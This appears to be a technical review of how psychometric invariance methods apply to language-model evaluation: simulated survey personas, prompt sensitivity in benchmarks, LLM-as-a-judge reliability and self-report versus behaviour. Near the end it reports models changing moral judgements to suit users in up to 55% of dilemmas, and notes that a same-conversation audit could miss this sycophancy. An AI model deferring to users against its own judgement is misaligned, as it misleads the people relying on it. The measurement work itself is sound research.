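The last row of the table measures how many separate patterns the 15 answers contain. It would be 15 if the answers were uncorrelated and 1 if they all moved together. For 15 questions, the measure works out as

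$$D = \frac{15}{1 + 14\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different questions. The reported values imply a typical correlation of about 0.20 in people, 0.38 in Gemini and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini. An attitude to one subject therefore reveals much more about a simulated person's other attitudes than about a real person's.

The likely reason is that the models rely on the same few values for many questions. Personal values account for 70% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, and country accounts for 9%. For people, the figures are 37% and 32%. The models give most weight to values that resemble the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers but only 14% for people, whose answers were better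 predicted by country.

The researchers also removed the three most influential attributes for each question from 1,000 personas. The variance explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230, so GPT-5-mini had been using those attributes. The share of answers that fell on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%, although one might expect answers to vary more when the model has less information about the person.

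### Effects on loadings and fit

Missing individual variation can affect invariance tests in several ways, most simply by leaving the items with too little noise. Suppose four items each have a loading of 0.6, all the intercepts are equal, the trait has a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.64 in people but only 0.16 in the simulated sample.

| | People | Simulated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unstandardised loading | 0.60 | 0.60 |
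| Standardised loading | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Correlation between two items | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The simulated questionnaire looks far more reliable, but it would fail only the strict step, because the metric and scalar steps use the unstandardised loadings and the intercepts. Cipriani and colleagues found this pattern in their two AI questionnaires when they compared simulated with real people. CFI barely changed up to the scalar step, then fell at the strict step from 0.961 to 0 on one questionnaire and from 0.949 to 0.390 on the other. Something other than too little noise could also cause this pattern, since the researchers describe the simulated anxiety data as having more residual variation than the real data.

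Low noise also increases the misfit caused by small flaws in the model. If similar wording gives two items an extra covariance of 0.05, the unexplained correlation is 0.05 in people but almost 0.10 in the simulated sample. CFI may not reflect this, because strong correlations also make the baseline model of unrelated items fit much worse. This may be why the digital-competence data had a respectable CFI of 0.954 but an RMSEA of 0.083, well above the customary cutoff of 0.06.

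The loadings change if the persona influences some items more than others. Suchecki and Florès asked how interested people were in politics and how much influence the political system allowed them. For GPT-5-mini, the persona explained 0.054 of the variance on the first question and 0.192 on the second, compared with 0.208 and 0.204 in people. The square roots of these figures show that the persona's effect was about half as large as in people on the first question and nearly as large on the second. If both questions measured political engagement and the persona acted only through that trait, the ratio of the first loading to the second would be about half the human ratio, and the metric step should fail.

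Intercepts would probably differ too. On the survey's three questions about trust in other people, Gemini's simulated people were 0.56 standard deviations less likely than the real participants to say that most people can be trusted, but 0.17 more likely to call people fair and 0.51 more likely to call them helpful. A difference in one trait can't move three similar items in opposite directions. Suchecki and Florès did not run invariance tests, but these shifts suggest that a comparison of average trust between people and Gemini would fail at the scalar step.

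### Where the correlations between questionnaires come from

A completed questionnaire gives a model even more personal detail. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave several models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to 20 Big Five items and had them predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and self-compassion. The correlations between traits closely followed the human pattern but were stronger. Regressing Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations on the human ones gave a slope of 1.42. The slope was the same when each item had its own call, so earlier answers in the same conversation could not have caused the exaggeration.

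Liu and colleagues suggest that the models filter out measurement error. Error weakens the correlation between two questionnaires:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35. A model that reproduced the true correlations would then have a slope of 1/0.7, or 1.43, without exaggerating anything.

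Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this explanation with 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires. They put each questionnaire in the prompt in turn and had the model answer the others, one item per call. The 14 open models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest weakened the human correlations, while the larger ones generally strengthened them, with slopes of up to 1.53. After the researchers corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39.

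This result depends on the correction. When Hsu and colleagues used all 16 subscales instead of the seven whole questionnaires, the corrected slopes for the same models fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which would mean no exaggeration. They attribute this to four personality subscales with only two items each, whose low reliability estimates probably inflate the corrected human correlations. When they kept only the five most reliable subscales, the slopes were above 1.2 again. Their explanation is plausible, but those five subscales give only ten pairs to compare.

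Over-determination offers a simpler explanation. Suppose anxiety and loneliness correlate at 0.4 in people, and a model is given only someone's anxiety score. Its best prediction for loneliness is a fixed multiple of that score. Across many people, these predictions correlate perfectly with anxiety because they leave out everything else that affects loneliness. Real prompts contain many answers, so the correlation stays below 1, but it still exceeds the human one. Liu and colleagues found that the models that exaggerated the correlations most also predicted individuals best, as one would expect if the better models were making better guesses. This mechanism can also raise correlations above their true values, which filtering out measurement error can't do.

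The correlations therefore have two sources. The rows differ because each prompt contains a real student's answers, while the links between questionnaires come from what the model learned about people in training. Hsu and colleagues checked that the models were not merely repeating answers from the prompt, and one model's correlations were still exaggerated when they removed the questionnaires' names. A factor analysis of such data would partly measure the students and partly the associations between traits that the model learned.

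Hsu and colleagues also looked for these beliefs inside the models. For each of the 16 subscales, they compared the model's internal activity under very high and very low answers to get a direction for each trait. In the largest instruction-trained model, Qwen 2.5 14B, traits that go together in people tended to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two patterns. Without instruction training, the same model had a correlation of only 0.13, yet its answers still exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. Apparently, a model can connect the traits without similar directions, or the method misses some of the internal structure. The researchers do not claim that the directions produce the answers.

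Good agreement with human correlations doesn't require a language model. In the first audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, a purely statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82 on overall similarity to the human data, compared with 0.81 for the best of 37 language models. Exaggerated correlations can mislead researchers about causes. The human data showed no effect on seven paths where one variable might have influenced another through a third, but the simulated data showed significant effects on four of them.

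### Two studies of values from 2024

Two earlier studies examined whether a model can supply a population of coherent people. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models a 57-item questionnaire on 19 personal values. In people, these values form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as independence and excitement, tend to matter to the same person, while opposite ones, such as independence and conformity, do not.

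With a basic prompt and no persona, the models gave answers that either hardly varied or contradicted one another on items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues concluded that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent values. They then tried adding names, demographic details, invented personas or "value anchors" to the prompt. Value anchors are instructions to answer as a person who cares about one particular value, and they generally worked best. On a measure where 0 means a perfect match with the human circle, Gemini Pro at temperature zero scored 0.87 with the basic prompt, 0.71 with names and 0.11 with value anchors.

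Rozen and colleagues also showed how an anchor produces the correlations. The models gave the highest score to the anchored value, fairly high scores to its neighbours and the lowest to the values opposite. A sine wave described this pattern well for most models. Suppose a value at angle $\theta$ on the circle scores $m + a\cos(\theta - \phi)$ when the anchor is at angle $\phi$. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is

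$$r = \cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Neighbouring values, about 19 degrees apart, correlate at 0.95, and opposite values at nearly −1. The model's responses must reflect which values go together, but the evenly spread anchors supply the variance needed to produce a circle.

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested whether personas stay distinct when the context changes. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, and hold a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. Each model then answered a values questionnaire, with each item asked separately after the same conversation. Rank-order stability is the correlation between the personas' order on a value after one topic and their order after another. For example, it is high if Gandalf scores above Gollum on benevolence whatever the topic.

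The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached a stability of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Human studies had found 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though years of growing up should change someone more than a conversation about chess. As the conversation grew, stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43, and the personas' values became more alike.

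Rank-order stability is different from invariance. If talking about chess lowered every persona's answer to one item by the same amount, the order would stay the same but the scalar step should fail. If the personas' values themselves changed, the order would change even though the questionnaire worked as before. Losing distinct personas still matters for invariance tests, which need a trait that varies across rows.

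Kovač and colleagues also measured stability within a single respondent, meaning whether its ten values keep the same order across topics. Without a persona, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84, and this did not decline in longer conversations. A model can therefore have a fairly stable profile of its own while failing to keep its personas distinct.

Later studies have mixed results. *Stable Personas* (2026) finds that differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variance in persona scores. However, the personas were designed to range from low to high intensity, and large differences between them make other variation look small. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that describing a location or an event shifts personality scores, by amounts that depend on the model. Several locations raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's openness and extraversion scores, while GPT-4o-mini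 showed smaller, less consistent changes.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) applies the same question to models instead of personas, ranking nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. About a fifth of the variance in average scores came from models reacting differently to the same context, and no single ranking held in all five contexts.

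## Prompt wordings as groups and test cases as respondents: PrismEval and a study of AI judges

In the persona studies, the prompt described the respondent. Prompts also contain details that don't, such as the order of the answer options, and evaluators want a test to work the same way regardless of those details. Prompt wordings are therefore a natural choice of groups, but each group needs multiple rows of data, and a single model gives each group only one. PrismEval, a method for analysing benchmark scores, has this problem. A study of language models that grade texts avoids it by using the texts as respondents.

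### Thousands of prompts as groups

PrismEval comes from a University of Washington doctoral dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026). It treats each prompt configuration as a group and looks for differential item functioning, which here means that a task's own difficulty shifts between configurations. Psychologists usually test for differential item functioning across a few groups, such as men and women, and estimate separate parameters for each. With 6,000 configurations and 100 tasks, the difficulties alone would require 600,000 parameters.

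A random item-effect model avoids this by treating a task's difficulties under different prompts as draws from one distribution. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Method for Detecting Intersectional DIF*, developed a model of this type for groups of people. The probability that respondent $i$ in group $s$ gets item $j$ right is

$$P(y_{ijs}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(a_j\theta_{is} + b_{js})]}$$

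where $\theta_{is}$ is the respondent's ability, $a_j$ is the item's slope, which plays the part of the loading, and $b_{js}$ is the item's intercept in that group. The sum in the inner brackets is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance and log-odds of 1 mean 73%.

The model then splits the intercept into parts:

$$b_{js} = b_j + \sum_v \beta_{jv}x_{sv} + u_{js}, \qquad u_{js} \sim N(0, \sigma_j^2)$$

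Here $b_j$ is the intercept in a reference group, $\beta_{jv}$ is the effect of variable $v$ on item $j$, $x_{sv}$ records whether group $s$ has that feature, and $u_{js}$ is the remainder. Ren and colleagues used variables such as country and sex, while PrismEval uses features of the prompt. Suppose a task has an intercept of 1.0 under the standard prompt, reversing the options lowers it by 0.3, and numbering them instead of lettering them raises it by 0.1. The expected intercept for a prompt with both changes is 0.8. If the actual intercept is 0.2, then $u_{js}$ is −0.6, and the combination has made the task harder than expected from the two separate effects.

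The most general version of the model splits each group's average ability in the same way, so groups can differ in ability as well as item difficulty. A penalty then pushes $\sigma_j^2$ towards zero for items whose leftovers are small. The method flags the items that keep some variance.

Fitting the model exactly would mean averaging over every possible combination of abilities and leftovers. With 40 groups of 100 people and 20 items, there are 4,800 of these unknowns. Ren and colleagues instead approximate each unknown's distribution with a normal curve, and alternate between improving the curves and improving the parameters. In simulations, the method detected shifted intercepts well with 40 groups but less well with 10 groups of 50 people. It was poor at detecting shifted slopes, and when group abilities also varied, the results were unacceptable in nearly every condition. Such methods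 therefore seem better at finding failures of scalar invariance than of metric invariance.

The dissertation applies PrismEval to five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations. The answers come from *DOVE*, a dataset by Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), who sampled prompts along several dimensions at once. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were systematically more sensitive than others. A small set of tasks also had task-specific shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This is plausible, since a small change of format could make a model switch from one defensible answer to another. If so, evaluators could fix much of the problem by rewriting a few tasks. But how many tasks appear to shift depends partly on how the method divides an effect between the tasks and the model.

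### Harder tasks or a less capable model?

According to the dissertation, a prompt can change both the difficulty of the tasks and the capability of the model, unlike the usual grouping variables in human testing. This makes a prompt more like a treatment in an experiment. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024) separates impact, a treatment's overall effect on the trait, from differential item functioning, the effects on single items that no overall change could explain.

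This separation breaks down if an effect is common to all the items. Suppose each group contains one model, with ability $\theta_s$ under prompt $s$. Add any number $c$ to the ability and subtract $a_jc$ from every intercept:

$$a_j(\theta_s + c) + (b_{js} - a_jc) = a_j\theta_s + b_{js}$$

The log-odds of every task stay the same, so no data on these tasks can distinguish the two descriptions. For example, a model solves three tasks 73%, 62% and 50% of the time under one prompt, and 62%, 50% and 38% under another. The log-odds have fallen by about 0.5 on each task. If all slopes are 1, the model may have become less capable by 0.5, every task may have become harder by 0.5, or both may have changed.

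The researcher also cannot estimate the slopes within such a group, because one model under one prompt has only one level of ability. Putting all five models in each group helps very little, because with five models the correlation between two unrelated tasks has a standard deviation of 0.5 by chance. The researcher can pool the groups by assuming that each task has the same slope under every prompt, but this assumes metric invariance instead of testing it.

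When all tasks shift by the same amount, a random item-effect model attributes the shift to ability. It assumes that task-specific shifts are independent, so if 100 tasks all fall by 0.5, a change in ability is far more probable under the model than 100 separate changes that happen to match. That assumption could be wrong, because a confusing answer format could make every task harder by about the same amount. The finding that few tasks have shifts of their own is therefore better evidence that prompts affect many tasks at once than that they affect capability.

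Distinguishing a prompt's effect on capability from its effect on the tasks is useful if capability under a prompt means something that carries over to tasks outside the test. An instruction to reason step by step probably changes capability in this sense, whereas reversing the options can matter only for questions that have options. If capability instead meant something fixed by the model's weights, which are the same under every prompt, then every prompt effect would be an effect on the tasks.

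### Anchor items

Anchor items are items that the researcher assumes the change of group doesn't affect. If the log-odds of anchor $A$ change by $\Delta\ell_A$, the change must come from ability, and the shift in any other item's intercept is what remains:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\Delta\ell_A}{a_A}, \qquad \Delta b_j = \Delta\ell_j - a_j\,\Delta\theta$$

Suppose a test has three multiple-choice tasks and one that asks for a written answer, all with slopes of 1. When the researcher reverses the order of the answer options, the log-odds of a correct answer fall by 0.4 on each multiple-choice task and stay the same on the written task. Two explanations fit these results equally well.

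| | Change in capability | Multiple-choice tasks | Written task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written task is an anchor | None | Each harder by 0.4 | Unaffected |
| As few tasks as possible shifted | Lower by 0.4 | Unaffected | Easier by 0.4 |

The first explanation seems right because the written task has no options to reverse. But researchers often lack such knowledge, as *Detecting differential item functioning across multiple groups using group pairwise penalty* notes, so they use methods that choose the anchors automatically. Many of these methods penalise item shifts, so they would lead to the second explanation. The penalty works well when most items are unaffected, but a change of prompt format may affect nearly all of them.

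The researcher must also know the anchors' slopes, and could estimate them from many other models if the slopes are the same for those models. Several anchors are better than one because the researcher can compare the change in ability that each implies. Ren and colleagues used four anchors among their 20 simulated items and needed them only for the main effects, since the penalty handled the rest.

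Researchers can also avoid the question by counting the whole general effect of a prompt as ability. PromptEval, a method introduced by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, analyses one model at a time and makes each prompt template a respondent. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ under template $i$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\theta_i - \beta_j)]}$$

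where $\theta_i$ belongs to the template and $\beta_j$ is the question's difficulty. All slopes are 1 and no question changes its difficulty between templates, so the method assumes the equalities that an invariance test would check. This matters little for its purpose, which is to predict how accuracy varies across wordings. On a large multiple-choice benchmark, it accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates from as many answers as two templates would normally need. But $\theta_i$ describes how well a wording works with one model, and would be a strange thing to call the model's capability.

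### The texts as respondents

Developers often have a language model grade the output of other models, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) examine whether such judges measure consistently when their instructions change slightly. They use the graded response model, a standard model for ordered ratings. The probability that text $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ under prompt variant $p$ is

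$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})]}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of getting at least $k$, and the discrimination $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the ratings separate better texts from worse ones.

Each variant has its own discrimination and thresholds, but a text keeps the same quality under all of them. If we treat the variants as groups and the texts as respondents, the log-odds of a rating of at least $k$ are

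$$\alpha_p\theta_j - \alpha_p\beta_{pk}.$$

The discrimination multiplies the trait, so it acts as the loading, and equal discriminations across variants correspond to metric invariance. The second term is an intercept, and each step of the scale has its own. If the thresholds are also equal across variants, so are the intercepts, which corresponds to scalar invariance. Texts of the same quality then have the same chance of each rating under every variant.

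The following table compares three variants by the chance that a text gets at least a 4.

| Variant | Discrimination | Threshold for a 4 | Text of quality 0 | Text of quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Harsher | 2 | 1.0 | 12% | 50% |
| Less sharp | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

The harsher variant keeps metric invariance with the original but breaks scalar invariance, while the less sharp one breaks both.

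This design solves PrismEval's problem. A news summary doesn't get worse when someone misspells a word in the judge's instructions, so if every rating falls, the thresholds must have moved. The texts serve as anchors, and because they differ in quality, the researcher can also estimate the discriminations. Benchmark data have no such anchors, because the trait they measure belongs to the model that reads the prompt.

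Choi and colleagues themselves compare the texts to students and the prompt variants to exam questions. Each text gets one rating per variant on a given criterion, so the same equation applies whether the four variants are treated as four questions in one group or as one question in four groups. Comparing the variants tests invariance across groups only under the second description.

### Seven judges and four versions of a prompt

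The study covered seven judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Llama 4, all at a temperature of zero. They rated news summaries, replies in a dialogue, answers to user queries, and generated or edited images, on 20 criteria in total. Each judge received the original prompt and three variants, one with typos in a few important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Choi and colleagues excluded larger changes, such as reordering the rubric, because they think such changes create a new measuring instrument.

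The study of AI judges did not constrain the discriminations or thresholds to be equal, so it contains no formal test of metric or scalar invariance. One reason is that some judges never use certain points of the scale, which makes these parameters hard to compare between judges. The study used two summary measures instead. Marginal reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not due to estimation uncertainty, and it had to reach 0.70. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, is calculated by measuring how much estimated quality varies among texts with the same rating under each of the four variants, then dividing the standard deviation of those four figures by their mean. Lower values are better, and the study accepted values up to 0.10.

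No judge met both limits on every criterion. For the summaries, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both limits, compared with 4 of 35 for the answers to user queries and none of 42 for the images. The table shows four cases, along with McDonald's omega, which measures how closely a judge's ratings agree across the four variants.

| Judge and criterion | $C_V$ | $\rho$ | Omega | Correlation with human ratings |
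|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance of summaries | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini, factual consistency of summaries | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, visual quality of edited images | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Prompt consistency is a poor substitute for a test of scalar invariance. Suppose the synonyms make a judge lower every rating by one point, so that texts rated 2 to 5 now get 1 to 4. Texts that shared a rating still share one, so $C_V$ is 0 even though every rating has dropped.

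A single text can also change $C_V$ a lot, because the formula divides by one less than the number of different ratings used. If three variants produce only 4s and 5s and the fourth produces 4s, 5s and a single 3, the figure for the fourth roughly halves and $C_V$ rises from 0 to about 0.25. Something like this might explain why GPT-4o-mini has a $C_V$ of 0.92 even though its ratings barely differ between variants.

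Low reliability needs similar caution. Choi and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limitation of the judge, but Gemini's ratings of factual consistency had a reliability of only 0.55 and the highest correlation with human ratings in the study. The two Qwen3 judges, whose reliability on this criterion was also below 0.70, had the next highest correlations, at 0.72 and 0.73. Most of the summaries were probably factually consistent, so nearly all of them got top ratings and the analysis could not rank them. The familiar requirement that respondents differ in the trait applies to texts too.

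The study also tried some remedies on the dialogue criteria. More detailed instructions usually improved prompt consistency, and asking the judge to reason first often improved it further. For the larger Qwen3 model, $C_V$ on the naturalness of replies fell from 0.23 to 0.13 with detailed instructions, and to 0.06 when reasoning was added. With GPT-4o-mini, however, adding reasoning raised it from 0.21 to 0.47. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one mainly improved reliability.

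### Whose idea of quality?

Choi and colleagues call $\theta_j$ an intrinsic property of the text, but they estimate it separately from each judge's ratings, so it includes anything that affects those ratings under all four variants. If a judge always rates longer answers higher, length becomes part of its quality estimate. For the images, reliabilities were between 0.80 and 0.96, yet correlations with human ratings ranged only from −0.25 to 0.22. The judges were ranking the images fairly precisely on something, but apparently not on what people meant by quality, as Choi and colleagues also suggest. They leave to future work an analysis of differential item functioning, which could reveal a preference for length.

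Estimating quality separately for each judge also hides differences in leniency. The model sets the average quality of the texts at about zero each time, so a judge that rates everything a point lower mostly gets higher thresholds, not lower estimates of quality. Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people by the distance between their distributions of estimated quality. They treat a large distance as a possible sign of leniency or strictness, which seems doubtful because such differences mostly affect the thresholds.

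Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, get around this by taking the qualities from people. They had language models rate social media comments for hate speech on ten items, and modelled the log-odds of a rater choosing one answer over the next less hateful one as

$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, meaning reluctance to choose the more hateful answer, and $\tau_k$ is a threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed $\theta_n$ and $\delta_i$ at values estimated from human annotators, which let them measure each model's severity. They used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

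They also let nine models set the scale without human anchors. The comments came out in nearly the same order as on the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart in difficulty, so a comment had to be far worse before the models agreed with the most serious descriptions. Models and people can therefore largely agree on which comments are worse even when the items work differently for the two groups.

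### Any source of variation can be measured

Generalizability theory, from psychometrics, explains why these studies can fill the rows with different things. It divides the variance of scores among sources such as people, questions, raters and occasions. The researcher wants to measure differences in one source, called the object of measurement, and the others contribute error. Lee Cronbach and colleagues, who originated the theory, took people as the object. In 1976, "The symmetry of generalizability theory", by Jean Cardinet, Yvan Tourneur and Linda Allal, extended the method so that other sources could be the object. Bambanota Mokonzi's *Le modèle de la généralisabilité* describes this extension by symmetry as part of the theory's development.

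An example from *Generalizability Theory*, a review by Shavelson and Webb (1981), shows how the roles can be exchanged. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored every interview for anxiety. The estimated variances were 1.84 for survivors, 0.49 for interviewers and 0.21 for raters. The interactions contributed 1.82 (survivor and interviewer), 0.27 (survivor and rater) and 0.03 (rater and interviewer), and 1.58 remained. To find out how well the average scores distinguish survivors, divide the survivor variance by itself plus the error that affects comparisons between survivors:

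$$\frac{1.84}{1.84 + \frac{1.82}{2} + \frac{0.27}{2} + \frac{1.58}{4}} = 0.56$$

Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether one interviewer draws out more anxiety than another. The same variances answer this question too, but the interviewers are now the object and the survivors contribute error:

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + \frac{1.82}{20} + \frac{0.03}{2} + \frac{1.58}{40}} = 0.77$$

The interaction between survivors and interviewers is error in both cases, but it matters less in the second because each interviewer's average covers 20 survivors. (The variance for interviewers comes from only two of them, so the 0.77 is very uncertain.)

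The studies of prompts and judges divide up the roles as follows.

| Study | Respondents | Items | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrismEval | Language models | Benchmark tasks | Prompt configurations |
| PromptEval | Prompt templates | Benchmark questions | None |
| Choi and colleagues | Texts and images | One rating criterion at a time | Prompt variants |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | Comments | Ten questions about hate speech | Raters |

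Calculating variances works with any of these choices, but it doesn't estimate loadings or test whether they are equal. An item with a different loading in one group would only add to an interaction. The choice also determines what has the trait, since $\theta$ always describes whatever fills the rows.

In the judge study, invariance therefore concerns how a model measures texts, not a disposition of the model. Suppose a developer has a judge rate the honesty of 500 answers, and the discriminations and thresholds are equal under every prompt. The developer would know that the judge applies the same standard to the answers whichever prompt is used. The judge might still lie to its own users, because a model that often lies can be good at spotting lies. Severity does belong to the judge, but it describes only how the judge grades.

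The developer could instead use the ratings to study the model that wrote the answers, for example by comparing its honesty under two prompts. But the two prompts would produce different answers, so the groups would no longer share the same texts. If the ratings fell, the cause could be a change in the writing model or in how the criteria work, and the developer would again need anchors or some other way to separate the two.

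## Sampling settings against personas: eleven models tested both ways

Each study so far has filled its rows in one main way, but Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used two in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave the same questionnaires to the same eleven models, once under different sampling settings and once with different personas, to find out whether a model's answers about itself predict how it behaves. They didn't test configural, metric or scalar invariance, so the study bears on invariance only indirectly, but it shows how much the results for one model can depend on the source of variation.

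### Two questionnaires and four tasks

One questionnaire was the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which measures general traits. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict specific actions. According to Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, the expectations they feel from others (the subjective norm) and how much control they think they have. The questions should match the behaviour being predicted in target, action, context and time. For example, one item asked whether the model intended to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds of a card game.

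The questionnaire on planned behaviour had two versions for each task, and each version asked about a different strategy.

| Task | What the model does | The two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds, where a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Avoid losses, or seek gains |
| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, and judges each again after the user suggests the opposite answer | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain |
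| Honesty | Answers 30 knowledge questions and rates its confidence, then sees each answer and rates it again | Match confidence to accuracy, or keep it stable |
| Implicit bias | Sorts words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups | Sort without bias, or sort quickly and intuitively |

The sampling grid combined three temperatures, three seeds and three short system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). One system prompt was blank and another was "You are a helpful assistant." The 27 settings, each used with two versions of the questionnaire, gave 54 rows per model and task. The 30 personas, which included a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians, gave 60 rows with the same two versions.

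In the shared condition, the model filled in the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation, with its answers still visible. In the separate condition, it did the task in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues scored the behaviour from 0 to 1 by how closely it followed the strategy named in the questionnaire. For each model, they correlated this score with the self-report across the model's rows, then averaged the correlations over the models.

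| Task and self-report | Shared, grid | Shared, personas | Separate, grid | Separate, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

With the grid and a shared conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was 0.40 when all the measured constructs were included. Kocielnik and colleagues describe this as reaching the human level. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis, reports a similar correlation of 0.45 between intentions and behaviour, but that figure describes differences between people rather than between runs of one model. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing under the grid, with correlations of at most 0.07 in the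 expected direction.

The models behind these averages differed widely. In shared conversations under the grid, a model's average over all the tasks ranged from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the conversations were separated, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) were clearly positive, and Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. With personas, the same two models were again the only clearly positive ones, at 0.40 and 0.50.

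### Priming or a common cause

A model's self-reports and behaviour could agree because training shaped both. They could also agree because of priming, if the questionnaire and the model's answers influence the behaviour that follows. Moving the behavioural task to a fresh conversation removes priming but not the effect of training.

Priming is the better explanation for the sycophancy results. After the questionnaire about independent judgement, the models changed their answers to suit the user in 0% of the dilemmas on average. After the questionnaire about deferring, they did so in 43%, and in a fresh conversation, 55%. A safety audit that asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same conversation could miss nearly all of its sycophancy.

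A questionnaire can affect how models behave on a task it doesn't mention. After the Big Five Inventory, the models deferred in 17% of the dilemmas and turned over 13.2 cards per round, compared with 8.9 cards in a fresh conversation.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) isolates the effect of showing a model its first answer when it answers again. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave it advice in some conditions, and asked again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

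Asking people about their intentions also changes what they do, but only a little. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations across 116 tests.

To separate the two explanations, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how far the two questionnaire versions shifted self-reports and behaviour in shared conversations. They divided the shift in self-report by the shift in behaviour, both in standard deviations. They attribute the low ratios, 0.12 for sycophancy and 0.56 for risk-taking, to priming, and the high ratios, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias, to stable dispositions. The low ratios are reasonable evidence of priming, but the high ones are weaker evidence of a common cause, because behaviour that the questionnaire doesn't affect may also be unrelated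 to the self-report.

### Within one model and between models

Rows from several models can vary together because each model's self-reports and behaviour change together from row to row, or because models with higher average self-reports also behave differently on average. Kocielnik and colleagues estimated the two effects in one regression, following the economist Yair Mundlak:

$$y_{mi} = \beta_0 + \beta_w(x_{mi} - \bar{x}_m) + \beta_b\,\bar{x}_m + e_{mi}$$

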